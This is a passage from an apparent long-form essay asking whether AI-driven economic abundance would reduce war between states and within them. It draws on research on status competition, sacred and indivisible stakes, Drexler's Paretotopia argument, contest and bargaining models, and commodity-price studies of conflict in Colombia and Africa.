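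William Wohlforth argued in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that states compete for status most when their ranking is unclear. If several states are roughly equal, each can cite some measure to argue that it deserves more deference than it gets. If one state is far ahead in every respect, the others may resent it but can't plausibly claim its place.

Wohlforth drew on psychology, including Tajfel's work, and supported his argument with historical comparisons instead of statistics. Before the Crimean War, none of the leading powers clearly outranked the others, and he thinks the quarrel over Christians in the Ottoman Empire became partly a test of who would defer to whom. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for prestige around the world. After 1991, when the United States was far ahead, Russia and China complained about American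 dominance but mostly avoided challenging it directly.

Fear could explain the years after 1991 equally well, since a state that is sure to lose has good reason not to fight, whatever it thinks of its rank. But if Wohlforth is right, how AI's benefits are spread among the great powers could matter more for conflict over rank than how large those benefits are. An even spread could make the great powers more equal and therefore less sure of their ranking, though people usually regard it as the hopeful outcome.

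### Scarcity in a world of free goods

Alfano and Maffettone imagine a machine that makes any good or service at no cost. At first only some people have one, and later everyone does. Once everyone can get Prada trainers for free, they no longer show that their owner is special. Alfano and Maffettone expect people to turn to whatever is still scarce, especially other people's time. A hand-carved table would impress guests because a carpenter had spent a month on it, even if the machine could make a better one in a second.

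Machines already make furniture and clothes more cheaply than people can, and handmade versions have become luxuries. Some shirtmakers embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt, which makes it look handmade.

Alfano and Maffettone wanted to show that people would still have jobs, and their conclusion is fairly optimistic. It is less reassuring given that rulers have often taken other people's time by force, and that command over people would be one of the few luxuries left if goods were free. Hobbes listed other men's persons, as well as their cattle, among the things violent men wanted to master.

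They acknowledge that their argument would fail if the machine could also copy people, because human time would then be as plentiful as trainers. But people could still create scarcity by keeping others out. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024), Imas and Madarász tested whether people want something more when others can't have it. In one experiment, which Chicago Booth describes, 274 people could bid up to $15 for a custom T-shirt. When the researchers barred a few people at random from bidding, the remaining bidders' average bids almost doubled, even though they faced less competition. In other experiments, which didn't use an auction, people would pay more for a good as the researchers barred more people from getting it.

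Governments also value membership in exclusive clubs. Five countries have permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, and Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned to join them. UN members could create fifty more permanent seats by amending the charter, which would take almost no material resources. But a permanent seat would then carry much less prestige, and its veto would be much less of a privilege.

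### Whether rivalry over rank must be violent

Even if people always want rank, they don't all have to seek it on the same scale. A country can lead the world in football, film or medical research, and its citizens can take pride in that while another country has more aircraft carriers. With enough scales, many countries could be first at something. *Shortcut to Greatness* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2003) interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy this way, arguing that he hoped the Soviet Union could win respect as a moral leader instead of by matching American military power.

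Gorbachev won a good deal of admiration abroad, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and many Russians came to see his years in power as a humiliation. A government can't decide what others will admire. Having many scales of status helps only if people accept a high place on one as compensation for a low place on another, and a leader who cares mainly about military power will not accept success in football instead.

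States can also compete for status without killing anyone. In the race to the Moon, two hostile, heavily armed countries competed by spending money, and the only deaths were accidental. Alfano and Maffettone similarly argue that showing off through consumption is better than many other ways of establishing a ranking, and that it seems preferable to overt conflict. The main difficulty for this argument is Renshon's finding that victory in war raised a state's status, because leaders who want status have a reason to fight as long as winning wars earns it.

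What earns respect can change, however. European gentlemen used to fight duels over insults. They stopped because duelling came to seem criminal or ridiculous, not because they grew rich or stopped caring about their reputations. If war lost its prestige in the same way, states could keep competing for status without it, but abundance would have little to do with the change.

A more direct defence of the argument from abundance is that people who live very well may care less about who is ahead. The surveys give this some support, because two-thirds of the Germans did not choose a higher rank over a higher income. But people who were more satisfied with their income tended to care more about rank, which counts against the defence. So does the fact that the emperors who went to war in 1914 still cared about their standing, although they were among the richest people in the world.

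Fighting is costly, so rivals for rank have the same reason to avoid war as rivals for land. Suppose being recognized as the leading power is worth 100 to A and 100 to B. With the same odds and costs as in the earlier example, A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30. They can't both lead, but B could recognize A as the leader in return for a concession. If the concession is worth between 30 and 50 to each of them, both do better than by fighting. The bargaining range is 20 wide, as it was for land.

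States have sometimes settled disputes over rank without a payment. In London in 1661, the retinues of the French and Spanish ambassadors fought in the street over whose carriage would go first, and several men died. Louis XIV threatened war until Spain gave way. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, the European powers agreed to rank ambassadors of the same class by the date they took up their posts. This gave governments one less reason to quarrel, and no country had to admit that it was inferior to another.

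That rule worked because an ambassador's place in a procession was only a sign of rank. It did not settle which state was the most powerful in Europe. To settle a dispute of that kind, A would probably have to offer B something valuable, and more goods would not be enough if both countries already had all they could use.

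## Stakes that cannot be divided or bought

A state might give up its claim to be the leading power in return for something valuable. But when the stake is a holy place, a homeland or a form of government, people often say that no payment would be enough. If they mean it, paying them to stop fighting would fail even in a world that AI had made very rich.

An indivisible stake is one that the parties cannot, or will not, split or exchange for something else. The classic example is the baby in the Bible story of King Solomon, who proposed cutting it in half between the two women who claimed it. Most stakes, unlike the baby, can physically be split. A border can divide land, and two congregations can use one building at different hours. When people call a city or a shrine indivisible, they usually mean that at least one side refuses to divide or sell it.

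### Side payments, turns and lotteries

Suppose the prize worth 100 in the earlier example is a throne that only one side's candidate can occupy. The side without the throne gets 0, while A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30, so neither will simply give way.

Fearon accepted that this could make war rational, but he doubted that it explained many wars, because negotiators can divide the value of something indivisible. A could take the throne and pay B 40. The two candidates could take turns, with A's candidate reigning three years out of every five. Or the states could draw lots, giving A the same 60% chance it would have in a war. Each method gives A 60 and B 40, at least on average, and leaves both states better off than war would.

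Governments have often used the first method. Before the age of nationalism, princes regularly bought and sold land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Lotteries are rarer, though Mafia bosses have apparently used them to share out construction contracts among families.

A dispute over who would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon doubts that anyone suggested alternating kings, which would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain. He concludes that domestic politics, not the nature of the stake, usually prevents such bargains. Nationalism also made it harder for leaders to trade provinces as kings once had.

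Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility does not explain war at all. A war over a throne is already a lottery, and a destructive one, so both sides would do better by drawing lots at the same odds. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 30 to it on average, so it has a reason to attack. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. In his view the obstacle is a commitment problem, since neither side can bind itself to accept a loss. A side payment is easier to enforce, because A can pay B in yearly instalments and stop if B attacks.

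Powell's argument assumes that the two sides care only about who gets the prize and the lives and money lost in fighting. Believers may also care about how they lose the prize. Someone who thinks God gave a hill to his people may consider it honourable to lose the hill in battle but shameful to lose it in a lottery, even if the odds are the same. He would not prefer the lottery to war, even though it would spare both sides the losses of fighting.

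### Holy places

In *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of his 2009 book *War on Sacred Grounds*, the political scientist Ron Hassner explains why believers don't treat one holy site as a substitute for another. They go to a sacred place to communicate with the divine, receive blessings and find meaning. The better they think a site serves these purposes, the more central it is to their religion. Hassner uses a site's centrality and vulnerability to judge how willing believers are to use violence over it.

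Jews identify the rock on Jerusalem's Temple Mount as the foundation stone of the world and the place where their Temple stood. Muslims believe that Muhammad prayed on the same rock and ascended from it to heaven. An identical rock somewhere else would not replace it for either group.

Religions have already made many copies of their holiest places. A synagogue recalls the Temple, and a mosque faces Mecca and takes its layout from the first mosque in Medina. Hassner notes that small local houses of worship are less attractive to attackers. But their design and rituals constantly remind worshippers of the original, so the copies have not made people care less about it.

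Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, quotes Hassner as saying that negotiation or compromise cannot resolve conflicts over sacred space. Sosis, an anthropologist, agrees that shrines are generally indivisible but thinks scholars have wrongly extended the idea to whole territories. A shrine has definite boundaries, but a believer's idea of a holy land is abstract and may bear little resemblance to the land in dispute. According to Sosis, Israeli governments from 1972 proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel. Yet Israel transferred governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the Israeli settlers in 2005. The wars in Gaza since then show that giving up a sacred claim does not by itself bring peace.

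People also bend rules about holy ground when they need to. Saudi Arabia barred Jews from entering, but during the first Gulf War it reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers, who wore dog tags labelled "Protestant B".

### Offering money for peace

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students to find out how people react to an offer of money for something they call sacred. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

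All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study. The researchers counted an issue as sacred to participants who rejected any trade over it, however great the benefit to their people. By this test, the Land of Israel was sacred to 46% of the settlers. Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return were both sacred to 54% of the students, and the right of return was sacred to about 80% of the refugees.

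Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version required a painful compromise. Another version added money or some other benefit, and the last added a concession by the other side on something that it held sacred. These are four of the six deals, all of which would create two states:

| Participants | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
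|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
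| Students | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

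In the other two deals, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the other side's violence.

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to make no practical difference. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would take in no refugees whether or not the Palestinians gave up the right of return.

The added benefits reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but increased both among people who did. Symbolic concessions made those who held the issue sacred less angry in all three groups. They also reduced support for violence among settlers and refugees, although Ginges and colleagues did not report this for the students. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that a settler would intensely support a violent response fell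 by three-quarters. Participants did not think the concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so that can't be why they objected less.

People can refuse money in a survey without losing anything, and some may have been holding out for a better offer. The sums were also modest. A billion dollars a year was roughly $140 per Israeli, and an automated economy might be able to pay a thousand times as much.

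There is some evidence that a larger offer can make matters worse. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes a 2005 study that asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. In interviews, they explained that a small payment could help a family that had lost a wage earner and perhaps its house, but a large one would make it look as if the bomber had died for money.

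The Lakota Sioux, many of whom are poor, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the US government has claimed since 1877. They say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. But they are not at war with the United States, which they would have no chance of defeating. A stake that is not for sale leads to war only if both sides think fighting is better than going without it. In the throne example, B would let A have the throne for nothing if a war would cost B more than 40.

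### Later tests

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar experiment on 1,997 Iranians. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face new sanctions if it refused.

About 14% of those asked about nuclear energy held it sacred. Among them, the offers and threats together lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The effect on approval was weak and met the usual standard of significance only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. Among the 13% who held nuclear weapons sacred, offers and threats had no such effect. So an offer of money does not always backfire when people hold something sacred. The researchers recruited participants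 online, and 83% were men. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2007 study.

*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports that some later studies offered people real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously and then burn the paper. The researchers counted a refusal as one sign of a sacred value.

Atran also reports that secular ideals can be sacred. In 2025, his team surveyed 613 people in Taiwan whose work would matter in an invasion, such as military reservists and first responders. Of these, 49% held democracy sacred and felt that their identity was fused with Taiwan's. The survey did not test whether they would accept money to live under another government, but it suggests that many would be hard to buy off.

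*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* compared 256 possible deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both groups valued more than the status quo. The most popular deals included practical benefits such as freedom of movement and access to holy sites for everyone. Letting everyone pray at a site does not require either side to sell it. But even if each group favours a deal overall, an angry minority may be able to wreck it.

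### How Northern Ireland became negotiable

The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that territory becomes indivisible because of how politicians justify their claims to it. They choose arguments to gain an advantage in negotiations, but those arguments can make it hard for them to compromise later. For example, a leader who wins supporters by calling a province a sacred part of the nation can't easily admit later that the other side has a legitimate claim to it. Monica Toft, whom Sosis quotes, sees no good reason to think that indivisibility created by people is easier to overcome than natural indivisibility.

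People did settle a dispute of this kind in Northern Ireland, which Goddard studied along with Jerusalem. Nationalists wanted the territory to join the Republic of Ireland, whose constitution claimed the whole island, and unionists wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended a 30-year conflict that had killed about 3,500 people, and *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* notes that people often hail it as a model.

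Under the agreement, Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people vote to leave. Residents can be British, Irish or both, and unionists and nationalists share power in its government. Irish voters also removed the territorial claim from their constitution. The negotiators left sovereignty undivided, to be decided by a future vote, and divided other things, such as citizenship and government posts. That is a little like Powell's lottery, because neither side could be sure of winning the vote and both had to agree to accept the result.

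Outside governments did spend money on peace in Northern Ireland, through the International Fund for Ireland from 1986 and a European Union programme from 1995. The money went to jobs and community projects, and recipients did not have to give up the hope of a united Ireland. The bombers' families made a similar distinction when they accepted help but not payment.

### What a richer world could buy

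Abundance would allow larger side payments, which could settle some disputes. By the researchers' test, more than half of the settlers did not hold the land sacred, and added benefits softened their opposition. But the same offer would anger the rest. Among the refugees, about four in five held the right of return sacred, so a payment would probably lose more support than it gained. Even a small loss of support can matter. In the 2006 Palestinian election, Hamas took 57% of the seats with 44% of the popular vote, against 41% for its more secular rival Fatah.

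Buying peace could also become harder as everyone grew richer. Atran and Axelrod report that many policymakers think people eventually trade away things they call sacred, because resources are scarce and they need other things too. If those policymakers are right, abundance would weaken the pressure to trade. A poor country might give up a province for food and electricity, but one that already had all it could use would have no reason to. Side payments would therefore work best while some countries were rich and others still lacked something, which is the situation Amodei's plan depends on.

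Symbolic concessions don't require money. In 2006, a Hamas spokesman told the researchers that talks about the right of return could begin once Israel apologized for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948". A retired Israeli general told them that Israel could deal with Hamas once the group recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Neither side made the concession the other wanted.

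## What greater wealth does to the incentive to fight

People may refuse to give up a shrine at any price, but states have also fought over provinces, oil fields and income, which do have a price. According to the weak version of the argument from abundance, people who already have plenty gain little by taking more of such things, so fewer quarrels over them are worth a war. This argument depends on diminishing marginal value, which means that each further unit of a good tends to be worth less to its owner than the one before. But greater wealth also adds to the incentive to fight, because there is more to win.

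### Drexler's thousandfold growth

Drexler (2018) considered two rivals who expect AI to multiply their combined resources by a thousand. He made the argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in an article of the same name. Economists call one outcome Pareto-preferred to another if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A "Paretotopia" is a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

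Suppose A and B hold 1 unit each and their total is about to grow to 3 units. If A takes 90% of the total, B is left with 0.3 and is much worse off than before. If the total instead grows to 2,000 units and A takes 90%, B is left with 200, which is 200 times what it started with. Drexler said that billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the world's poor would have only orbital spacecraft, and he added that he was serious.

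He also argued that A has little reason to be greedy. An equal split gives A 1,000 units, and a successful grab gives it 1,800. But a grab might start a conflict that destroys all the new wealth and leaves A with the 1 unit it has now. Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling adds the same value. On that scale, 1,000 units are worth 6.91, 1,800 are worth 7.50, and 1 is worth 0. If the grab fails with probability q, its expected value is 7.50 × (1 − q), which is more than the 6.91 from an equal split only if q is below about 8%.

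This answer depends heavily on the assumption that value is logarithmic. If value is instead linear, so the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, A does better by grabbing whenever the risk of failure is below about 44%.

On a logarithmic scale, A gains 0.59 by taking 90% instead of half, whether the total is 3 units or 2,000. Drexler's article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes the difference between these shares as becoming relatively small, but on this scale it stays constant while the loss A risks grows. A failed grab leaves A 0.41 worse off than an equal split when the total grows by half, and 6.91 worse off when it grows a thousandfold.

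Drexler deals with this in a footnote. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and could double it, then asks how much the same person would care about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. On a logarithmic scale, both doublings matter equally, but most people would care far more about doubling what they have now. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on what people already have when they choose.

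The gain itself shrinks only if value grows even more slowly than the logarithm. One possibility is bounded value, which approaches a ceiling as wealth grows. Suppose x units are worth 1 − 1/x, so that 1 unit is again worth 0 and the ceiling is 1. An equal share of 2,000 units is then worth 0.9990 and a 90% share is worth 0.9994. The table shows the highest risk of failure at which a grab is still worth attempting under each assumption.

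| Growth in total resources | Linear value | Logarithmic value | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| 10 times | 47% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 times | 45% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 times | 44% | 8% | 0.04% |

Growth makes grabbing less attractive in every column, but it makes little difference to someone with linear value once resources have grown tenfold.

A logarithmic scale also makes it easier to reach a deal. Suppose A is 95% sure that its grab would succeed. It would accept a guaranteed 1,237 of the 2,000 units instead. B would give up as many as 1,847 to avoid a conflict that would probably leave it with 200 units and might leave it with 1. Any division that gives A between 62% and 92% of the total is therefore better for both sides than a fight, so a large imbalance of power need not lead to war, though the settlement would be unequal.

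### When a failed grab costs less

All these figures assume that a failed grab destroys all the new wealth. That is reasonable for a nuclear war, and Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict. But if the growth survives the conflict and an unsuccessful A still gets 10% of the total, a grab is worthwhile on the logarithmic scale when the risk of failure is below 27%. This threshold is the same whether resources have grown tenfold or a millionfold, so expected growth then does nothing to discourage greed.

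The argument is therefore much stronger for total war than for the small, quick seizures of territory that Altman found states have come to prefer since 1945. Pakistan, for example, was not obviously risking its whole economic future when its troops occupied the ridges near Kargil.

Bounded value gives A a stronger reason not to fight in this case. If failure leaves A with 10%, a grab has positive expected value, before counting casualties, when the risk of failure is below 10%. But A can gain at most 0.0004 on a scale where everything it could ever have is worth 1, and losing a few hundred soldiers would probably matter more to it than that.

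Drexler also says that his argument needs a single decision covering the whole expansion, rather than a long series of smaller ones. Multiplying output by a thousand takes about ten doublings, and Binder expects an automated economy to double in about a year, after a slower start. If a government looked only one doubling ahead, an equal split would give it 2 units and a successful grab 3.6. On the logarithmic scale, it would do better by grabbing at any risk of failure below 46%, and it would face the same temptation the next year. Governments would have to believe in the thousandfold growth before it arrived, which is why Drexler wanted officials to start discussing it early. He hoped that quarrels over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd.

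He doesn't expect growth to solve every problem. He thinks large differences in wealth could continue while everyone lived well, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". He treats the fear of attack as a separate problem that better defences might solve.

### Wants that have no ceiling

The value people place on food, medicine or comfort is roughly bounded. But once people have satisfied those wants, they may spend the rest of their wealth on things they never tire of. Forethought, a research organization that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, published *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. The paper considers people who are millions or billions of times richer than anyone today.

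Moorhouse and MacAskill think very rich people would spend most of their resources on whatever they tire of most slowly, which may not be altruism. A more hopeful argument is that most people also want to do some good and their selfish wants usually run out first, so as they get richer, more and more of each extra dollar should go to helping others. But someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. Others might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival does.

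The behavior of today's billionaires is some evidence against the hope that great wealth quickly satisfies people's desire for more. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This doesn't show that they have linear wants, since many keep their money invested in companies they control.

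People with limited wants could be satisfied at the start, leaving the remaining choices about war to people who want resources without limit. The 44% in the table is the relevant figure for this second group, who might also end up owning most resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people with limited wants would be less willing to take risks for large rewards, and might sell resources they had little use for to people who always want more.

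The same article describes how people with linear wants could still gain from cooperating. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with copies of themselves, and values a galaxy of something everybody likes, such as happy civilizations, a thousandth as much. If they all agree to produce what everybody likes, each person gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of copies, which is worth a thousand times as much to them. But each would rather keep making copies and let the others produce what everybody likes.

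The bargain fails with two owners instead of a million. Each owner would trade a galaxy of copies for two galaxies of the shared good, each worth a thousandth as much to it, and would lose almost all the value it started with. Two great powers could gain from the bargain only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as its private one. The bargain is therefore more promising for a world with many independent owners than for a contest between the United States and China.

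### Contests over a larger prize

Drexler compares grabbing with sharing but leaves out what rivals spend on getting ready to fight. In the contest model that Sheremeta tested, which covers that spending, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If A spends a and B spends b on a prize worth V, A can expect

V × a / (a + b) − a.

A keeps spending until one more unit of effort adds only one unit to its expected prize. For two equal rivals, this happens when each spends V/4. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25 to win 50 on average, and together they waste half of the prize. If the prize is worth 1,000, each spends 250 and they still waste half. Greater wealth therefore increases the total waste and never leads the rivals to spend less.

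In another version, which economists call guns and butter, each side divides its workers between producing goods and fighting over everyone's output. If the two sides are equal, each puts half its workers into fighting. Making every worker ten times more productive doesn't change that share, because a fighter can win ten times as much but could also have produced ten times as much.

These results depend on the prize growing with the economy. If two countries compete for a strip of land worth 100 and the rest of their wealth grows tenfold, they still spend 25 each, which is now a much smaller share of their wealth. That supports the weak argument, as long as richer people don't also value the land more, as they tend to in cities. Contest models also leave out negotiation, so while they may describe arms races fairly well, they can't explain why the rivals don't agree on a division and save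 the money.

### Bargaining over a larger prize

In Fearon's model, where rivals can negotiate, a larger prize makes disagreements about who would win more likely to lead to war. Suppose sides A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. They can reach a deal as long as A's estimate of its own chance of winning is no more than 20 percentage points above B's estimate of A's chance. If the prize grows to 1,000 and the costs stay the same, that limit falls to 2 points.

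Suppose war would cost each country 10, and A puts its chance of winning at 62% while B puts A's chance at 58%. With a prize of 100, A insists on at least 62 − 10 = 52 and B will concede up to 58 + 10 = 68, so they have room for a deal. With a prize of 1,000, A insists on at least 610 and B will concede only 590. The same disagreement now leads to war, although both countries could become far richer by sharing. If the costs of war also grow tenfold, to 100 each, the two estimates can again differ by up to 20 points without ruling out a deal, and greater wealth has made no difference.

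Whether the costs of war would rise with wealth depends on how states fight. Bombing a rich city destroys more than bombing a poor one, and richer people generally pay more to avoid a risk of death, which are both reasons to expect higher costs. But a clash between machines on an asteroid might cost little compared with the minerals at stake, and a fight between a few soldiers on an empty ridge may risk only a small part of what their countries own.

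V in this model is the value of the prize to the two sides, not its size. If value is logarithmic, then at any level of wealth, ending up with 90% of the total instead of 10% is worth 2.2, and a war that destroys half of what someone owns costs them 0.7. Greater wealth then makes bargaining neither easier nor harder, because the prize and the costs of war stay in proportion. It makes bargaining easier only if value is bounded or the costs of war grow faster than the prize. If value is linear, greater wealth makes bargaining harder unless the costs keep pace.

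### Wages and loot

So far each side has been a single decision-maker with one pile of resources. Inside a country, the people who fight are usually workers who could be doing something else, so it matters whether new wealth goes to them. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2011) examines this with a model of crime and civil war in an economy with two industries. One, such as oil, uses a lot of capital and few workers, while the other, such as farming, uses many workers and little capital. People can work in either industry or join a third group that produces nothing and steals part of everyone's income.

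People move between honest work and looting until the two pay the same. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that this happens when

share of income stolen = wages' share of income × share of people who loot,

where wages' share is what workers would earn if nobody looted. The formula does not contain the total amount of wealth. If wages and the return on capital both double, looting pays twice as much but so does work, and the number of looters stays the same.

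If income shifts from wages to capital, looting increases. In one example, an economy has 100 people, and n looters steal a fraction n / (150 + n) of its income. About 4 people loot when wages make up 65% of income, and about 17 do when wages make up 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a small shift from wages to capital could cause a large rise in conflict.

New technology can therefore reduce looting or increase it, depending on which industry it improves. A better way to grow a crop that needs many workers raises wages and draws people away from looting. A better way to pump oil expands an industry that needs few workers, while farming shrinks and lays off more people than oil hires. Wages fall, and there is more to steal. Dal Bó and Dal Bó give a case in which a 5% improvement in the capital-heavy industry raises the economy's total output, but further improvements drive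 so many people into looting that output falls and even the owners of capital end up poorer.

Conflict can increase even if wages rise. If capital can't move between industries, a jump in the oil price may raise wages somewhat but oil income much more. Looting then becomes more attractive because the income to be looted has grown faster than wages.

One remedy in the model is to tax capital and use the money to top up the wages of people in honest work. Giving everyone the same amount of money does not help in the same way, because people would receive it whether they worked or looted. However, the model treats an extra dollar as equally valuable however much money a person already has. Someone who already had a good house and plenty of food might not risk prison or death for more, even if looting paid better than work.

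### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports both coffee, which takes many workers to grow and pick, and oil, which takes few to pump. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used this difference to test the theory on the country's civil war. They tracked attacks and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, and compared how violence changed in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil with how it changed elsewhere when world prices moved. Fighting in one Colombian town has little effect on the world price of coffee, so the price changes are a reasonable substitute for an experiment.

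| Change in world price | Effect in municipalities producing the good, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Coffee fell 68%, 1997–2003 | 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes, 14% more deaths |
| Oil rose 137%, 1998–2005 | 14% more paramilitary attacks |

Violence increased in the coffee regions because they got poorer and in the oil regions because they got richer. Dube and Vargas call the first an opportunity cost effect, because lower wages mean a worker gives up less by joining an armed group. They call the second a rapacity effect, because there is more wealth to seize. Consistent with these explanations, wages and working hours fell in the coffee regions, and oil brought more money to local governments. Lower prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco were also associated with more fighting, as were higher prices for coal and gold.

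Satellite data showed no extra coca planting in the coffee regions after the price fell. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that ruined coffee farmers switched to growing coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and that the drug trade brought the violence.

The armed groups paid their members and stole from the public. An earlier draft by Dube and Vargas (2008) reports that paramilitary groups paid regular wages above the legal minimum, and that some people joined the guerrillas in hard times for the food and clothing. Thieves had drilled so many holes in Colombia's main oil pipeline that people called it "the flute". The groups could also profit without taking the oil itself. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

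### Mines in Africa

In *This mine is mine!*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) looked for the same effect across Africa. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and recorded which had active mines, what the mines produced, and whether any violence took place there in each year from 1997 to 2010. For 14 minerals, they tested whether a mining area became more violent when the world price of its main mineral rose.

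A typical rise in mineral prices, by one standard deviation, increased the chance of violence in a mining area in a given year from 16.9% to 22.5%. Prices climbed steeply over these years, largely because China and India were buying more. Berman and colleagues estimate that the boom accounted for 14% to 24% of the average level of violence in African countries.

The money also paid for fighting elsewhere. After a rebel group captured a mining area, its fighting roughly tripled. Rises in the price of minerals from a group's home region also led it to fight more outside that region. In Colombia, violence rose partly because armed groups could hire poor workers cheaply. In Africa, income from mines seems to have sustained rebellions that would otherwise have run out of money.

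The data on this violence include riots and protests as well as battles, so part of the increase could come from miners demanding a share of the higher price. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of whole countries gave contradictory results, and that one found no link between commodity prices and the start of civil conflicts. There is therefore better evidence that valuable minerals make existing conflicts worse than that they start new ones.

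The effect was weaker in countries with less corrupt institutions, although democracy and the rule of law made little difference. Violence was mainly associated with foreign-owned mines, but less so when the companies operated in less corrupt countries or followed codes of social responsibility. There was some evidence that international schemes for tracing minerals and publishing payments reduced the risk. These results suggest that wealth need not cause violence if armed groups can't easily take the money.

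### Whether AI wealth would be more like coffee or oil

Nobody has studied an economy run mainly by AI, so any answer has to be inferred from these models and from the effects of coffee, oil and mines on fighting. For a time, AI wealth might have the same effect as coffee wealth. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise output at first by directing human workers. If that made workers more valuable to employers, their wages would rise and they would have more to lose by fighting.

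Later, wealth from AI would probably resemble oil wealth more closely. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a world after AGI in which human labour no longer has economic value. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of machines, chips and land, and people would give up no wages by joining an armed group. Robots could make such a country much richer than Colombia, yet it could still have the large amount of seizable wealth and low earnings from work that Dal Bó and Dal Bó associate with conflict.

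A basic income would change the incentive to fight less than one might expect, at least in their model, because people would receive it whether they fought or not. It would discourage fighting if the government stopped paying anyone who took up arms. It might also discourage fighting because loot might matter less to people who already lived very comfortably. The studies of Colombia and Africa can't test that possibility, since they mostly concern poor people.

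It is harder to judge how easily someone could steal AI wealth. A data centre stays in one place, as an oil field does, and needs few workers. Meierding argued that conquerors gain little from stolen oil partly because local people sabotage the wells. An automated factory has hardly any local workers to resist an invader, and the invader could bring its own robots. That would remove one obstacle to profitable conquest. But the owner might be able to lock the machines remotely, and a captured data centre would soon fall behind without new chips. Armed groups might do better to follow the paramilitaries in the Colombian oil towns and take over the government that taxed the machines.

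Resources in space raise a similar problem, because nobody would own them at first. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring.

Machines might also do the fighting, which would weaken the link between wages and conflict. Dal Bó and Dal Bó proved that growth in capital-heavy industries increases conflict only if fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. A government that sends a robot to war gives up what the robot would have produced in a factory. If robots did all the work in both places, growth would raise both the value of what a government gives up to fight and the value of the loot, and the mix of industries would no longer affect the incentive to fight. A government with an automated army would not need recruits, though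 low wages would still make it easier to recruit rebels to fight with rifles.

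## Power, security and the transition to advanced AI

A state that has all the goods it wants can still fear its neighbour's army. Economic growth may leave both states with less to gain from conquest, but it also lets each pay for a larger army, which gives the other more to fear. Two states that want only safety can therefore end up at war.

### The security dilemma

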